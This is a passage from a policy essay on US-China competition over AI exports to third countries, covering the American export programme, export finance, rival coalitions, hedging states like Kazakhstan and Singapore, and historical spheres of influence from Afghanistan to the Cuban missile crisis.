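Replacing Chinese telecom equipment has been expensive even for the United States. Congress first provided $1.9 billion for small American carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, then raised the total to nearly $5 billion in December 2024. These carriers, most of them rural, together had only a small share of American subscribers. A poorer country with Huawei equipment throughout its national network could hardly afford to do the same. Those who favor contesting every market conclude that the United States should offer a complete AI product, with financing,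 before countries adopt Chinese systems.

The advice to arrive early is sound for data centres, which take years to build and can tie a customer to one supplier's systems. It applies less well to servers and models. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and a start-up can replace an open-weight model in weeks, whereas a mobile operator may keep a base station for a decade. Washington will therefore get a second chance in some AI markets sooner than it did in 5G.

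### How the export programme works

The American AI Exports Program is the main attempt to act on this lesson. President Trump created it in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320. According to EXIM, an order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, so officials now call the program the American SI Exports Program.

The programme works through consortia, groups of companies that together offer a foreign customer everything it needs. Between April and June 2026, the Commerce Department invited proposals for "pre-set" packages that a consortium could sell in many countries. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Companies submitted 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce official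 David Fogel said this was three times the number expected and called the contest "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. One of them, led by the business-software company Salesforce, sells AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and on other companies'. American commercial diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as a menu. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consortia also receive diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and priority referral for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

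The second route may be more useful than the first. A ministry that already has a data centre and wants only a model and an application doesn't need a five-layer package, and many countries already own some Chinese equipment. The full-stack requirement suits the rarer country that is starting from nothing or wants to replace everything.

The department that promotes these exports also restricts them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), published the day the department named the consortia, describes a new rule on sales of AI chips to data centres run by outside companies. The rule tightens limits in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, including Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica. Singapore's government is now seeking "trusted access" (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI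 infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026). Each new licence rule gives foreign buyers another reason to doubt that American supply will last, even though Washington has good reasons to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Only months before this rule, the government made Anthropic suspend a model for foreign users.

### What Washington has financed

By late November the programme had produced a list of approved sellers, but there was little evidence of sales. The Export-Import Bank's own initiative for such exports, first called ExportAI and now ExportSI, offers insurance, loan guarantees and direct loans. When Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on it in May 2026, it was unclear which countries and companies would benefit. The bank's description of the initiative still lists no deals it has financed.

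The initiative does remove an obstacle. EXIM normally limits its support according to how much of an export comes from the United States, which restricts financing for servers whose most valuable parts are made in Taiwan. The new terms let the bank count some of that foreign content. In the bank's example, this adds more than $80 million, or about a third, to the available financing.

The clearest example of a financed AI-related export comes from an older EXIM programme for competing with China. The bank approved a $66 million guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, with equipment from Cybastion, a small company based in Washington. EXIM says the deal displaced Chinese competition. One data centre is not a whole market, but $66 million is far less than the $1.5 billion per market in the earlier illustration, and the bank pays only if the borrower defaults. If the bank expected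 to lose 5 per cent of the guaranteed amount, the cost to the taxpayer would average $3.3 million.

These figures weaken the argument that Washington must abandon some markets because export finance is scarce. The bank had more than $100 billion in unused lending capacity in 2026, and a proposal before Congress could raise its overall ceiling to $205 billion, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. EXIM's 2024 total was therefore well below the legal limit.

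Other limits may be harder to lift. The bank must have a reasonable assurance of repayment, which rules out some of the poorest customers. Officials at Commerce and State have also warned that they lack the staff for their growing commercial work. An embassy with one commercial officer can't pursue 33 consortia's offers in every ministry, however much the bank is willing to lend.

Federal help may also make no difference to some deals. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A guarantee in Abidjan may produce a data centre that no American company would otherwise have supplied, while faster licences for a wealthy Gulf customer may only hasten a purchase that was already certain. If Washington counts both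 as victories over China, it could report large exports even if the programme does little in the markets where buyers are most likely to choose Chinese suppliers.

### The State Department's draft letter

In August 2026 American officials were also preparing to demand exclusivity. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The department wrote that a country could not combine the Pax Silica Declaration with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's, adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Reuters, in Taipei Times 2026). The draft did not mention China or WAICO by name, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not credibly be trusted partners in one technology ecosystem while joining China's initiative.

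Accounts conflict on whether the department sent the letter, partly because some headlines overstated what was known. The full title of Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, says the United States is telling 35 countries to pick a side, but the article notes that Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether its wording would change. The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment on it. Five days after the Reuters report, The Next Web described the letter as still unsent. Nobody has publicly confirmed since then that any government received it, so it is best treated as a leaked draft.

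The draft's reasoning was also flawed because it relied on the commitment countries make by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, which only 25 had signed by August. At least ten of the 35 intended recipients had therefore signed only the Opportunity Statement. Its signatories "affirm a shared vision" and express a desire to pursue certain policies, according to the text in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so a government that had signed only this statement could reasonably reply that it had never promised to stay out of anything.

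In October the department took a similar position on the record, telling the Associated Press in the statement that Fortune carried that trusted partners could not be "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. The test was now a country's conduct rather than its membership, as in the August draft, which could leave room for a government that joins WAICO but does little there. The department did not explain what counts as substantive. Kazakhstan, which had prompted the draft, still belonged to both coalitions. If it were expelled, Washington would lose a source of critical minerals, which Pax Silica exists to secure.

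### Primacy in the Americas, competition in Asia

American policy is most openly exclusive in the Western Hemisphere. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 promises to restore American pre-eminence there and to keep outside powers from owning or controlling strategically vital assets. It presents this as a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 against European interference in the Americas. It calls for sole-source contracts for American companies in countries that depend heavily on the United States, and for Washington to push out foreign companies that build infrastructure in the region.

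If applied to AI, sole-source contracts for national clouds would create a technological sphere of influence by shutting out other suppliers. The same strategy does not offer Beijing a comparable sphere in Asia. It calls for deterring a war over Taiwan, preferably through military superiority, and for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to lead worldwide.

The administration therefore claims a sphere for itself while contesting China's, much as Allison says the United States did after the Cold War. This gives Beijing little reason to leave Latin America alone, since doing so would not free it from American competition in Central or Southeast Asia. The American claim is also far from secure. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed only two Latin American members of the coalition in June, Argentina and Costa Rica, and not Brazil, the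 region's largest economy.

### Excluding Chinese suppliers or outbidding them

Analysts who want Washington to compete in many markets disagree about whether it should demand that customers reject Chinese systems. Patrick Cronin, who works on Asian security at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, would exclude them. The argument for exclusion is strongest where a single Chinese component could expose everything connected to it, as in a defence ministry's network or a data centre full of restricted American chips. It is weaker for a chatbot that helps farmers identify crop diseases, since a government could run an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers without sending data to China.

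The Carnegie Endowment's paper on exports and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, favour competing with Chinese suppliers by offering cheaper finance, local data centres and products that suit local needs. Carnegie only partly supports contesting every market, since it doubts that Washington can afford to make such offers everywhere.

Outbidding Chinese suppliers has a practical advantage over excluding them, because a customer can accept an American offer without publicly breaking with Beijing. The administration sometimes appeals to customers' wish for independence. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government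 that takes that phrase literally will expect to choose its own suppliers, including Chinese ones.

Critics of the pressure campaign reply that demands fail when countries have no affordable alternative. The 5G dispute supports their argument, and Chinese suppliers also undercut American ones in cloud services. A letter from the State Department would not change those prices, but a guarantee like the one in Côte d'Ivoire could make an American offer easier to finance.

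Buyers also have to consider whether the offer will last. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, calls Pax Silica overdue but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the two powers. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he says that many governments already worry about depending on the United States, and asks whether they would want to bet on Trump policies that may not last. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, an essay sympathetic to the coalition, warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals, and of lost faith in American leadership if the promised projects are never built. A government can switch chatbots fairly cheaply, but if it gives up Chinese investment for an American data centre, it needs to know that the chips will still arrive under the next president.

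## The case against dividing the world at all

The third position is that the United States and China should compete for customers everywhere without trying to shut each other out. Washington would neither concede regions to China nor demand that customers give up Chinese suppliers, so a country could buy its mobile network from Huawei and its cloud services from Amazon. Some supporters oppose American primacy and fear that spheres would make conflict more likely. Others are economists and China specialists who doubt that either power could manage with only its own sphere, or would stay within it.

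### Restrainers who reject spheres

Jake Werner, Paul Heer and Sarang Shidore criticized Goldstein's proposal to leave Taiwan in a Chinese sphere in the same Responsible Statecraft symposium. They agree with Goldstein that the United States should not try to dominate Asia, but they doubt that dividing it would bring peace. All three were writing about general strategy, not AI.

Werner, who directs the Quincy Institute's East Asia programme, thinks conflict has grown because each power increasingly treats the other's gain as its own loss. Giving each power its own region would not change that, because each would still want more markets and materials and would look for them in the other's region. Werner expects this to end in "a far more explosive conflict", and adds that China would never accept the arrangement anyway. He would prefer a deal in which both countries gain more from their ties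 with each other, and thinks Trump is more open to one than his advisers are.

The AI supply chain fits this argument fairly well, because its inputs and its customers are often in different places. A Chinese sphere that included Kazakhstan would contain minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure. An American sphere in South America would contain raw materials that China already buys in bulk. Each power would therefore have a lasting reason to seek resources in the other's sphere. The argument is much weaker against quiet non-contestation, because Washington could decline to subsidise a cloud contract in Madagascar, for example, without American buyers losing access to any mine.

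Heer, of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, thinks overlapping spheres are safer. He warns that seeking exclusive American influence in the region would invite a cold war with China there, and that accepting overlap could avert it. In AI, overlap would require Washington to tolerate Huawei's network in a country where American cloud companies also operate, and Beijing to tolerate those companies.

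Shidore, who directs Quincy's programme on the Global South, doubts that the powers could agree on a boundary. China is now almost America's equal and would expect recognition as the leading power in Southeast Asia and South Asia, far more than Washington is likely to offer. The countries in between would also resist. Shidore argues that much of the Global South is richer, shrewder and more independent than it was in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Although India, Indonesia and Vietnam cannot reorder the international system, they can make it very hard for either power to dominate their neighbourhoods. An attempted carve-up would also provoke an intense nationalist response.

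Another participant, Ransom Miller of the Institute for Global Affairs, describes a trade deal that complicates that claim. Malaysia agreed to let the United States review foreign deals over its critical minerals and infrastructure, and to match American tariffs on other countries. Cambodia accepted many of the same terms. A government that would denounce an open division of the world may still give one power a say over its dealings with the other in a trade agreement. Shidore's argument is therefore more persuasive about a division that the powers announce than about one that results from many separate agreements.

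### What the two economies need

Brookings' *Why spheres of influence are useless*, by the economist Carlo Bastasin, argues that neither power could support itself within a region. China saves more than 43 per cent of its national output and the United States only 18 per cent. A country that saves more than it invests at home has to lend or invest the difference abroad and runs a trade surplus, while one that saves less than it invests has to attract foreign money and runs a deficit. In the year to September 2025 the American trade deficit was about $1 trillion and the Chinese surplus more than $1.2 trillion.

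A regional sphere would solve neither problem. Latin America also saves about 18 per cent of its output, too little for its own development, so it could not finance the United States. The eleven countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) import goods worth less than half of China's surplus, and often send Chinese goods on to other countries. Bastasin would accept spheres only as a temporary phase while China shifted to consuming more and the United States to saving more. He suggests that European-style welfare states would help with both, but admits they are politically unlikely.

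These figures are strong evidence against closed regional economies, but a technological sphere would not have to be a closed economy. The United States could stop promoting American AI in Central Asia and still trade with the region in everything else, and Chinese savings could continue to flow anywhere.

Bastasin's point about scale applies more directly. Designing a new 3-nanometre chip, among the most advanced, costs more than $1 billion, and the cost per chip falls steeply as sales rise. Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet earn around half their revenue outside the United States. Companies that depend on foreign sales will press their governments to keep foreign markets open. But much of these companies' foreign revenue presumably comes from rich countries that no version of the proposal would concede, so the loss from leaving Tajikistan to Huawei would be small. The need for scale is also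 one of the main arguments for contesting every market, and it gives both powers a reason to enter markets that a bargain would assign to the other.

### A bargain needs a partner

A tacit division would work only if Beijing also stayed out of some markets, and Aaron Glasserman thinks Beijing would not. In *No, China Doesn’t Want Spheres of Influence* (Foreign Policy, 2026), he argues that China's interests are mainly economic and global, because it must export what its own consumers do not buy and import food and fuel from many regions. He treats Taiwan as a separate matter because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory, not as part of a sphere.

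Glasserman's main evidence is how China behaves towards its weaker neighbours. Afghanistan borders China, has valuable resources and is too divided to resist much, yet Beijing has held back investment and was content to let American troops provide security. In mainland Southeast Asia, it has tolerated governments that keep ties to both powers. When Washington made economic and diplomatic gains in Vietnam, China tried to improve its own relations with Hanoi instead of punishing it. He concludes that Beijing "might accept a sphere of influence for free" but does not want to commit resources to one.

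That conclusion is less of an obstacle to quiet non-contestation than it first appears. Selling cloud services to Tajikistan brings in money, whereas controlling Afghanistan would mean spending money and losing lives. If American companies left, China could acquire a technological sphere as a by-product of ordinary sales. Glasserman's evidence does count against a reciprocal bargain, in which Chinese companies would give up customers in Latin America in return.

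Glasserman also describes what happens when Washington tries to exclude China. In the autumn of 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing then announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports, which affected economies around the world. American officials called this a grab for power over supply chains. Glasserman thinks Beijing was retaliating, and that it reacted so strongly because it believed Washington was enlisting other countries against it. If he is right, demanding exclusivity from the members of Pax Silica risks the same response.

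An example with invented numbers shows why a bargain might fail even if both powers preferred it. Suppose each power's companies earn $10 billion a year in their own group of countries when the rival stays out. If they enter the rival's group, they earn another $4 billion and cost the rival $5 billion.

| | China stays out | China enters |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stays out** | Each earns $10 billion | US $5 billion, China $14 billion |
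| **United States enters** | US $14 billion, China $5 billion | Each earns $9 billion |

Both powers do better if they both stay out than if they both enter. But whatever the rival does, each gains $4 billion a year by entering, so the bargain depends on fear of retaliation. If the rival notices after a year and enters too, the power that cheated has gained $4 billion and then loses $1 billion a year, which uses up the gain in four years. If the rival takes three years to notice, the gain is $12 billion, and the losses take twelve years to use it up.

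An unwritten bargain over AI would be hard to police because companies make most of the sales and nobody would have defined what counts as entering a market. A Kenyan start-up that downloads Alibaba's Qwen has made no agreement with Beijing, and Beijing may not know about it. The earnings example also leaves out the customers. When both powers enter, their companies' combined earnings fall from $20 billion to $18 billion, but part of that loss is money other countries save through lower prices. A division that benefits both powers can therefore leave other countries worse off.

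There is little sign that the two governments are discussing such a bargain. Trump and Xi Jinping extended their trade truce in Washington on 24 September 2026, but agreed on little about AI beyond a channel for reporting incidents, and advanced chips were not on the agenda. Garcia Herrero (2026) argues in *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI* that the two powers can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both think it will decide their relative strength. Their contest over AI has therefore moved to third countries.

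### Kazakhstan joins both coalitions

Many of those countries are hedging, which means keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. Kazakhstan has gone further than most. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later, he attended the ceremony in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founding member of WAICO.

According to Chan and Tang, Pax Silica offers Kazakhstan technological partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains, while the government hopes that WAICO will give it a voice in setting AI standards. In return, Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres.

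Both sides are investing, and Xi met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to expand cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative. The Nvidia deal, worth up to $10 billion, does not show that the American side is ahead of China, which made $2.8 billion of direct investment in 2025. The $10 billion is the most that investors may spend over several years, while the $2.8 billion is what Chinese companies invested in one year, across all industries.

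Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, says that Kazakhstan does not want a "binary choice" but is in a "very precarious spot". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is more optimistic about such countries, which he calls "swing countries". He reasons that they have some power because Washington already has a network of allies, whereas Beijing must win over third countries to build a coalition of its own.

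Kazakhstan's experience is evidence for both views. Neither coalition has expelled it, and it has drawn investment from both powers. But the arrangement is only a few months old, and the State Department's October statement puts it at risk. A better test of hedging would be whether Kazakhstan still belongs to both coalitions once the data centres are running and it has more to lose.

### What Washington told Singapore

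Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica and does a lot of business with China. In *Le dilemme de Singapour* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian compares Singapore to Vienna or Helsinki in the Cold War, as neutral ground where the two powers and their companies can meet. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May 2026 that joining Pax Silica did not oblige it to choose between the powers, but in August Singapore received a letter from Washington telling it to choose.

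Other reports support only part of this. Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, did speak in Singapore on 21 May. According to GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026), he advised Southeast Asian countries to treat American and allied AI platforms as common infrastructure and build local applications on them. The article mentions no promise about China, though he may have made one in private.

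An earlier assurance is better documented. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) recounts that Helberg told the Hudson Institute in January that he was not interested in a "purity test", because applying one would soon leave the United States without friends. Singapore's digital ministry had described the Pax Silica Declaration as non-binding when the country took part in the founding summit (MDDI, 2025).

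The August part of the story is also doubtful. The only letter reporters have described is the leaked draft, and AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) said only that Washington was "preparing to tell" countries to choose. Washington's tone hardened between January and October, but Singapore is not known to have received an order.

Singapore did not act afterwards as if it had accepted a sphere of influence. On 9 September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that China had invited Singapore to take part in WAICO and that the government would consider it. ASEAN had no common position on either coalition, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Singapore was still considering the invitation in late October.

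The pressure in November was over chips. The new licence rule covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Washington listed the four Asian countries as posing a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would end up in China. American and Singaporean agencies are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said Singapore can help American officials check how companies use their chips.

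On 1 December Helberg said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access and that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. He explained that knowing a chip's location is not enough, because someone on the other side of the world may be using it. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) describes the remarks as an attempt to calm fears about supply across Southeast Asia.

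The licence rule treats Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, much like Indonesia, a member of WAICO. Choosing the American side therefore did not guarantee Singapore American chips, and joining WAICO did not single Indonesia out for worse treatment. This makes it harder for officials to persuade countries to choose a side, because a government will give up little for a membership that does not secure its supply of chips.

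### Indian and Gulf suppliers

If Washington and Beijing agreed to stay out of each other's markets, companies from other countries could still enter them. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Dhanani (2026) argues that countries in the Global South have new choices because China, India and the Gulf states are expanding the technology they offer. CSIS presents this as a challenge to American leadership. It would also challenge a Chinese sphere, since a Kenyan ministry that could not get an American bid might get an Emirati one.

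These suppliers may not be fully independent of the United States. The Middle East Institute describes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as possible AI back ends, whose data centres would do the computing for customers in Asia and Africa. But it sees them as part of an American-aligned system built with American companies. An African customer that rents Emirati computing power may still depend on Nvidia's chips and American export licences.

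The Gulf states do have some freedom to choose their own suppliers. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building a presence in the region's networks and data centres, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Some Gulf AI companies have since turned to American partners to obtain advanced chips, but the Chinese infrastructure still works. In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on an open Chinese model, although Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for chips.

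India's position is similar. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that a data-centre boom, helped by a 20-year tax holiday, is adding AI computing power faster than India can use it. The spare capacity could in principle serve foreign customers. But Rhodium also considers India central to American AI exports, despite the country's policy of non-alignment.

Indian and Gulf companies are therefore likely to give customers more sellers but not many more sources of chips. The extra sellers may still be worth having, since a nearby supplier may offer better terms, local languages or a second contract to fall back on. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the cases of India and the Emirates that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either.

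### Can hedging outlast the powers' permission?

Countries may be able to hedge only for as long as both powers let them. Singapore's prime minister, Wong, comes close to saying this in CNA's *Some US-China bifurcation may be inevitable, but Singapore still has room* (2026). He expects to do business with both sides provided that they do not collide, which is outside Singapore's control.

Washington has already shown that it can withdraw access. Its June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's new models, and a company that had built a product on them could not have known that Washington would later lift it. Indonesia's Batam data-centre campus is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia processors in early 2027, and any that have yet to arrive will probably need a licence under the November rule. Beijing presses countries too. Dylan Loh, a specialist in foreign policy, says in NTU's *China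 and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that such pressure is not new, but that the powers are now "much more prepared" to apply it publicly. China may be patient with hedgers partly because it needs members for its coalition, and it could become less patient.

Some countries that appear to be hedging may not mind choosing a side. In a 2026 survey cited by the Asia Society, 76.8 per cent of respondents in the Philippines said they would side with the United States over China if they had to choose. The Philippines and Singapore were the only ASEAN members to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration by September, and the Philippines probably signed to align itself with the United States.

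However, withdrawing permission can also hurt the power that withdraws it, which gives the larger hedgers some protection. Kazakhstan's minerals give it leverage. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. The country does 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, so a rupture would hurt American companies as well. Garcia Herrero expects that forcing countries to choose could send more of them to China's cheaper and more open models.

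Smaller and poorer countries have much less to bargain with. Wong and colleagues think ASEAN as a whole can still draw on both powers, but they say hedging matters far less to Cambodia and Laos than training and keeping skilled people. Neither country has an industry that Washington or Beijing would badly miss. If the two powers settled on a tacit division, countries like these would find it hardest to refuse their place in it.

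## How earlier spheres of influence worked and failed

A sphere of influence can reduce conflict between great powers, as supporters expect, and also harm weaker countries, as critics expect. Britain and Russia largely stopped quarrelling over Persia after they divided it in 1907, but Russian troops soon occupied the north of the country.

There is no agreed list of past spheres of influence, so nobody can calculate how often they succeeded. Hast (2011) found in *Beyond the Pejorative* that politicians often used the term but international relations scholars had hardly studied it. The argument over whether spheres work therefore rests on a few well-known cases, and each side tends to choose the ones that support its view.

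### Gorchakov's assurance on Afghanistan, 1869

In the 1860s Russian armies moved south through Central Asia towards British India, taking Tashkent in 1865 and Samarkand in 1868. Afghanistan was now the main country between the two empires. In 1869 the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, wrote to his British counterpart that Afghanistan lay "completely outside the sphere" in which Russia might exercise influence. Latham treats this letter as the first explicit use of a sphere to keep two empires apart.

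The letter did not settle where Afghanistan ended. Britain proposed a strip of neutral territory, but the two governments could not agree on one. Middleton (2019), in *The Great Game*, suspects that Russia still saw chances to expand. In 1873 Gorchakov repeated the assurance and accepted a British description of the northern frontier, much of it along the river Oxus. A British clerical error left out part of the line, which caused confusion later.

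Russia also assured Britain in 1873 that it did not intend to annex Khiva, a khanate north-west of Afghanistan. By June its troops had taken Khiva, and Kokand fell soon afterwards. Gorchakov's promise about Afghanistan covered neither khanate, but as Norris points out in *Anglo-Russian Agreement of 1873*, the independent states that should have separated the two empires no longer existed. British politicians also learned to distrust Russian promises. Hansard's *Motion for an Address* records the MP Edward Eastwick telling the Commons that the tsar had annexed Khiva in 1873 after disavowing any such plan in 1869.

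Neither power consulted the Afghan ruler, Sher Ali. He asked the British for money, weapons and a guarantee of his frontiers, and London refused. According to Sykes's *History of Afghanistan*, Konstantin Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan, kept writing to Sher Ali while St Petersburg was giving London "positive assurances" that Afghanistan lay beyond Russia's sphere of action.

The arrangement broke down in 1878 because of a dispute in Europe. Russia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Britain was trying to take away much of what Russia had won. To put pressure on the British, Russia moved troops towards the Afghan border and sent an envoy, Nikolai Stoletov, to Kabul. Middleton believes that Kaufman sent Stoletov on his own initiative, but Morrison, who worked in the Russian archives, finds in *Beyond the 'Great Game'* that the war minister ordered the mission. Morrison's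 account is better supported, and it means that a senior minister, not a disobedient general, set the promise aside.

The viceroy of India, Lord Lytton, insisted that Sher Ali receive a British mission too, then issued an ultimatum and invaded in November. The Russians had not expected a war and gave Sher Ali no help. A treaty in May 1879 put Afghan foreign policy under British control, but a mob in Kabul killed the British envoy that September and the fighting resumed.

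Russia had kept its main promise for about nine years, but Britain went on citing it for much longer. In 1902, two years after Russia had raised the subject of direct relations with Kabul, a minister still referred MPs to the published papers of 1873 (Hansard, 1902).

It is hard to say whether the promise kept the peace. Britain and Russia never fought each other over Afghanistan, even after Russian troops attacked an Afghan post at Panjdeh in 1885, where the border had not been agreed, and Britain put its fleet on full alert. Middleton argues that neither government wanted such a war and that the mountains made an invasion of India impractical. If so, the sphere deserves little credit for the peace. Morrison thinks the two powers did come close to war in 1878, though more over the Balkans and the Ottoman Empire than over Afghanistan. Britain did fight the Afghans, who had not been asked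 whose sphere they wanted to be in.

### The division of Persia, 1907

By 1907 Britain and Russia had stronger reasons to settle. Russia had lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution, and leading British diplomats now feared Germany more than Russia. On 31 August the two empires signed a convention on Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

The Persian part was largely a promise not to bid for contracts. Under the terms set out in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907*, Britain agreed not to seek concessions for railways, banks, telegraphs, roads, transport or insurance north of a line through Isfahan and Yazd. Russia made the same promise for the area southeast of a line through Birjand and Kerman to the port of Bandar Abbas. Each would let the other's companies win concessions in the other's area, and both could compete in the area between the two lines. Existing concessions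 stayed in force.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 is the closest political precedent for dividing AI markets because it divided commercial infrastructure in Persia, including the communications network. It also gave Britain and Russia a way to use Persia's debts to gain control over its revenue. Persia owed large sums to one bank under British control and another under Russian control, and the convention set aside Persian revenue from customs, fisheries, posts and telegraphs to repay them. If Persia fell behind, the two governments would hold a "friendly exchange of ideas" before either took over the sources of that revenue.

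In more than a year of negotiations, neither government told Persia what it was discussing. When the Persian envoy in London asked about rumours of a deal, the British foreign secretary assured him that they were unfounded. News of the deal was especially bitter for Persia's constitutional reformers, about 10,000 of whom had taken refuge in the British legation in Tehran because they expected British support.

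In the preamble to the 1907 Anglo-Russian Convention, Britain and Russia promised to respect Persia's "integrity and independence", but Russia invaded, occupied the northern provinces and collected taxes in some areas. In 1911 it demanded that Persia dismiss Morgan Shuster, an American whom the parliament had hired to reform its finances. With Russian troops advancing, the Persian government dismissed him and closed the parliament. Britain did little to restrain Russia because it wanted Russian help against Germany.

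The lines also went out of date quickly. In 1908 a British company struck oil in the south-west, inside the strip the convention had left open to both powers. In 1915 the two powers agreed that Britain would gain most of that strip. The new Soviet government repudiated the whole convention in 1918.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 lasted just over ten years. Latham credits it with ending Anglo-Russian rivalry in Central Asia, and the two empires fought on the same side from 1914. But Britain signed because it feared Germany, and that fear would probably have kept it on good terms with Russia anyway. The United States and China have no comparable common enemy to keep them to an agreement over AI.

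### Unwritten rules in the Cold War

*Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* (1983), by the political scientist Paul Keal, is the main study of tacit spheres, and Latham draws on it. During the Cold War, each superpower generally left the other's core area alone and competed in the rest of the world. They signed no treaty saying so, and American presidents publicly denied that Eastern Europe belonged to Moscow. According to Etzioni, Keal considered spheres unacceptable under international norms but thought they could limit the danger of armed conflict between the superpowers.

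The rule held in Hungary in 1956. Hungarians rose against their communist government in October, and on 1 November the prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that the country would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Three days later Soviet troops attacked Budapest. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled abroad. The Eisenhower administration had talked of liberating Eastern Europe, but it sent no troops. Its secretary of state had already said publicly that the United States did not see the region's countries as potential military allies.

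Etzioni says that Western restraint in Hungary avoided a superpower confrontation but did nothing for democracy or human rights. An unwritten rule may not be needed to explain that restraint. Hungary bordered no NATO country and the Soviet army was already there, so Washington would have had no good military option even if it had not recognised a Soviet sphere.

Cuba was a harder case because both superpowers had a claim to it, so each could believe it was defending its own sphere. The island lies about 90 miles from Florida, in the oldest American sphere, but Fidel Castro's government turned to the Soviet Union after the 1959 revolution. In 1961 the United States backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly installed nuclear missiles on the island, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Etzioni places Cuba in the Soviet sphere and therefore treats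 the American use of force as the breach, while most Americans at the time thought the Soviets had committed it by installing the missiles.

*Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (O'Rourke and Shifrinson, 2022) describes the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis as "essentially a tacit agreement about spheres". The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and in return the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Neither Cuba nor Turkey had a say in the bargain. It held partly because American aircraft could photograph the missile sites as Soviet crews took them apart.

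Outside the core areas the rules were weaker. Keal thought mutual respect failed when the superpowers became involved in wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Etzioni answers that the lines there were never clearly marked. This defence is a little too convenient, since it is easy to conclude after a war that the boundary was unclear.

The Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe lasted more than forty years and ended in 1989 without a rival using force to break it. Eastern Europeans removed their communist governments, and Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send troops to save them.

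### The conditions for a stable sphere

Latham, drawing on the researcher Evan Sankey, lists five features of spheres that have been less prone to war. In these spheres, everyone involved understands the boundaries, the dominant power can control the area and keep rivals out, the weaker states accept their position, the sphere doesn't overlap with another power's, and other great powers recognise it, formally or informally. The ratings below apply these conditions to the four cases in hindsight.

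| Condition | Afghanistan, 1869–78 | Persia, 1907–18 | Hungary, 1956 | Cuba, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capable patron | Doubtful | Russia yes, Britain less so | Yes | Doubtful |
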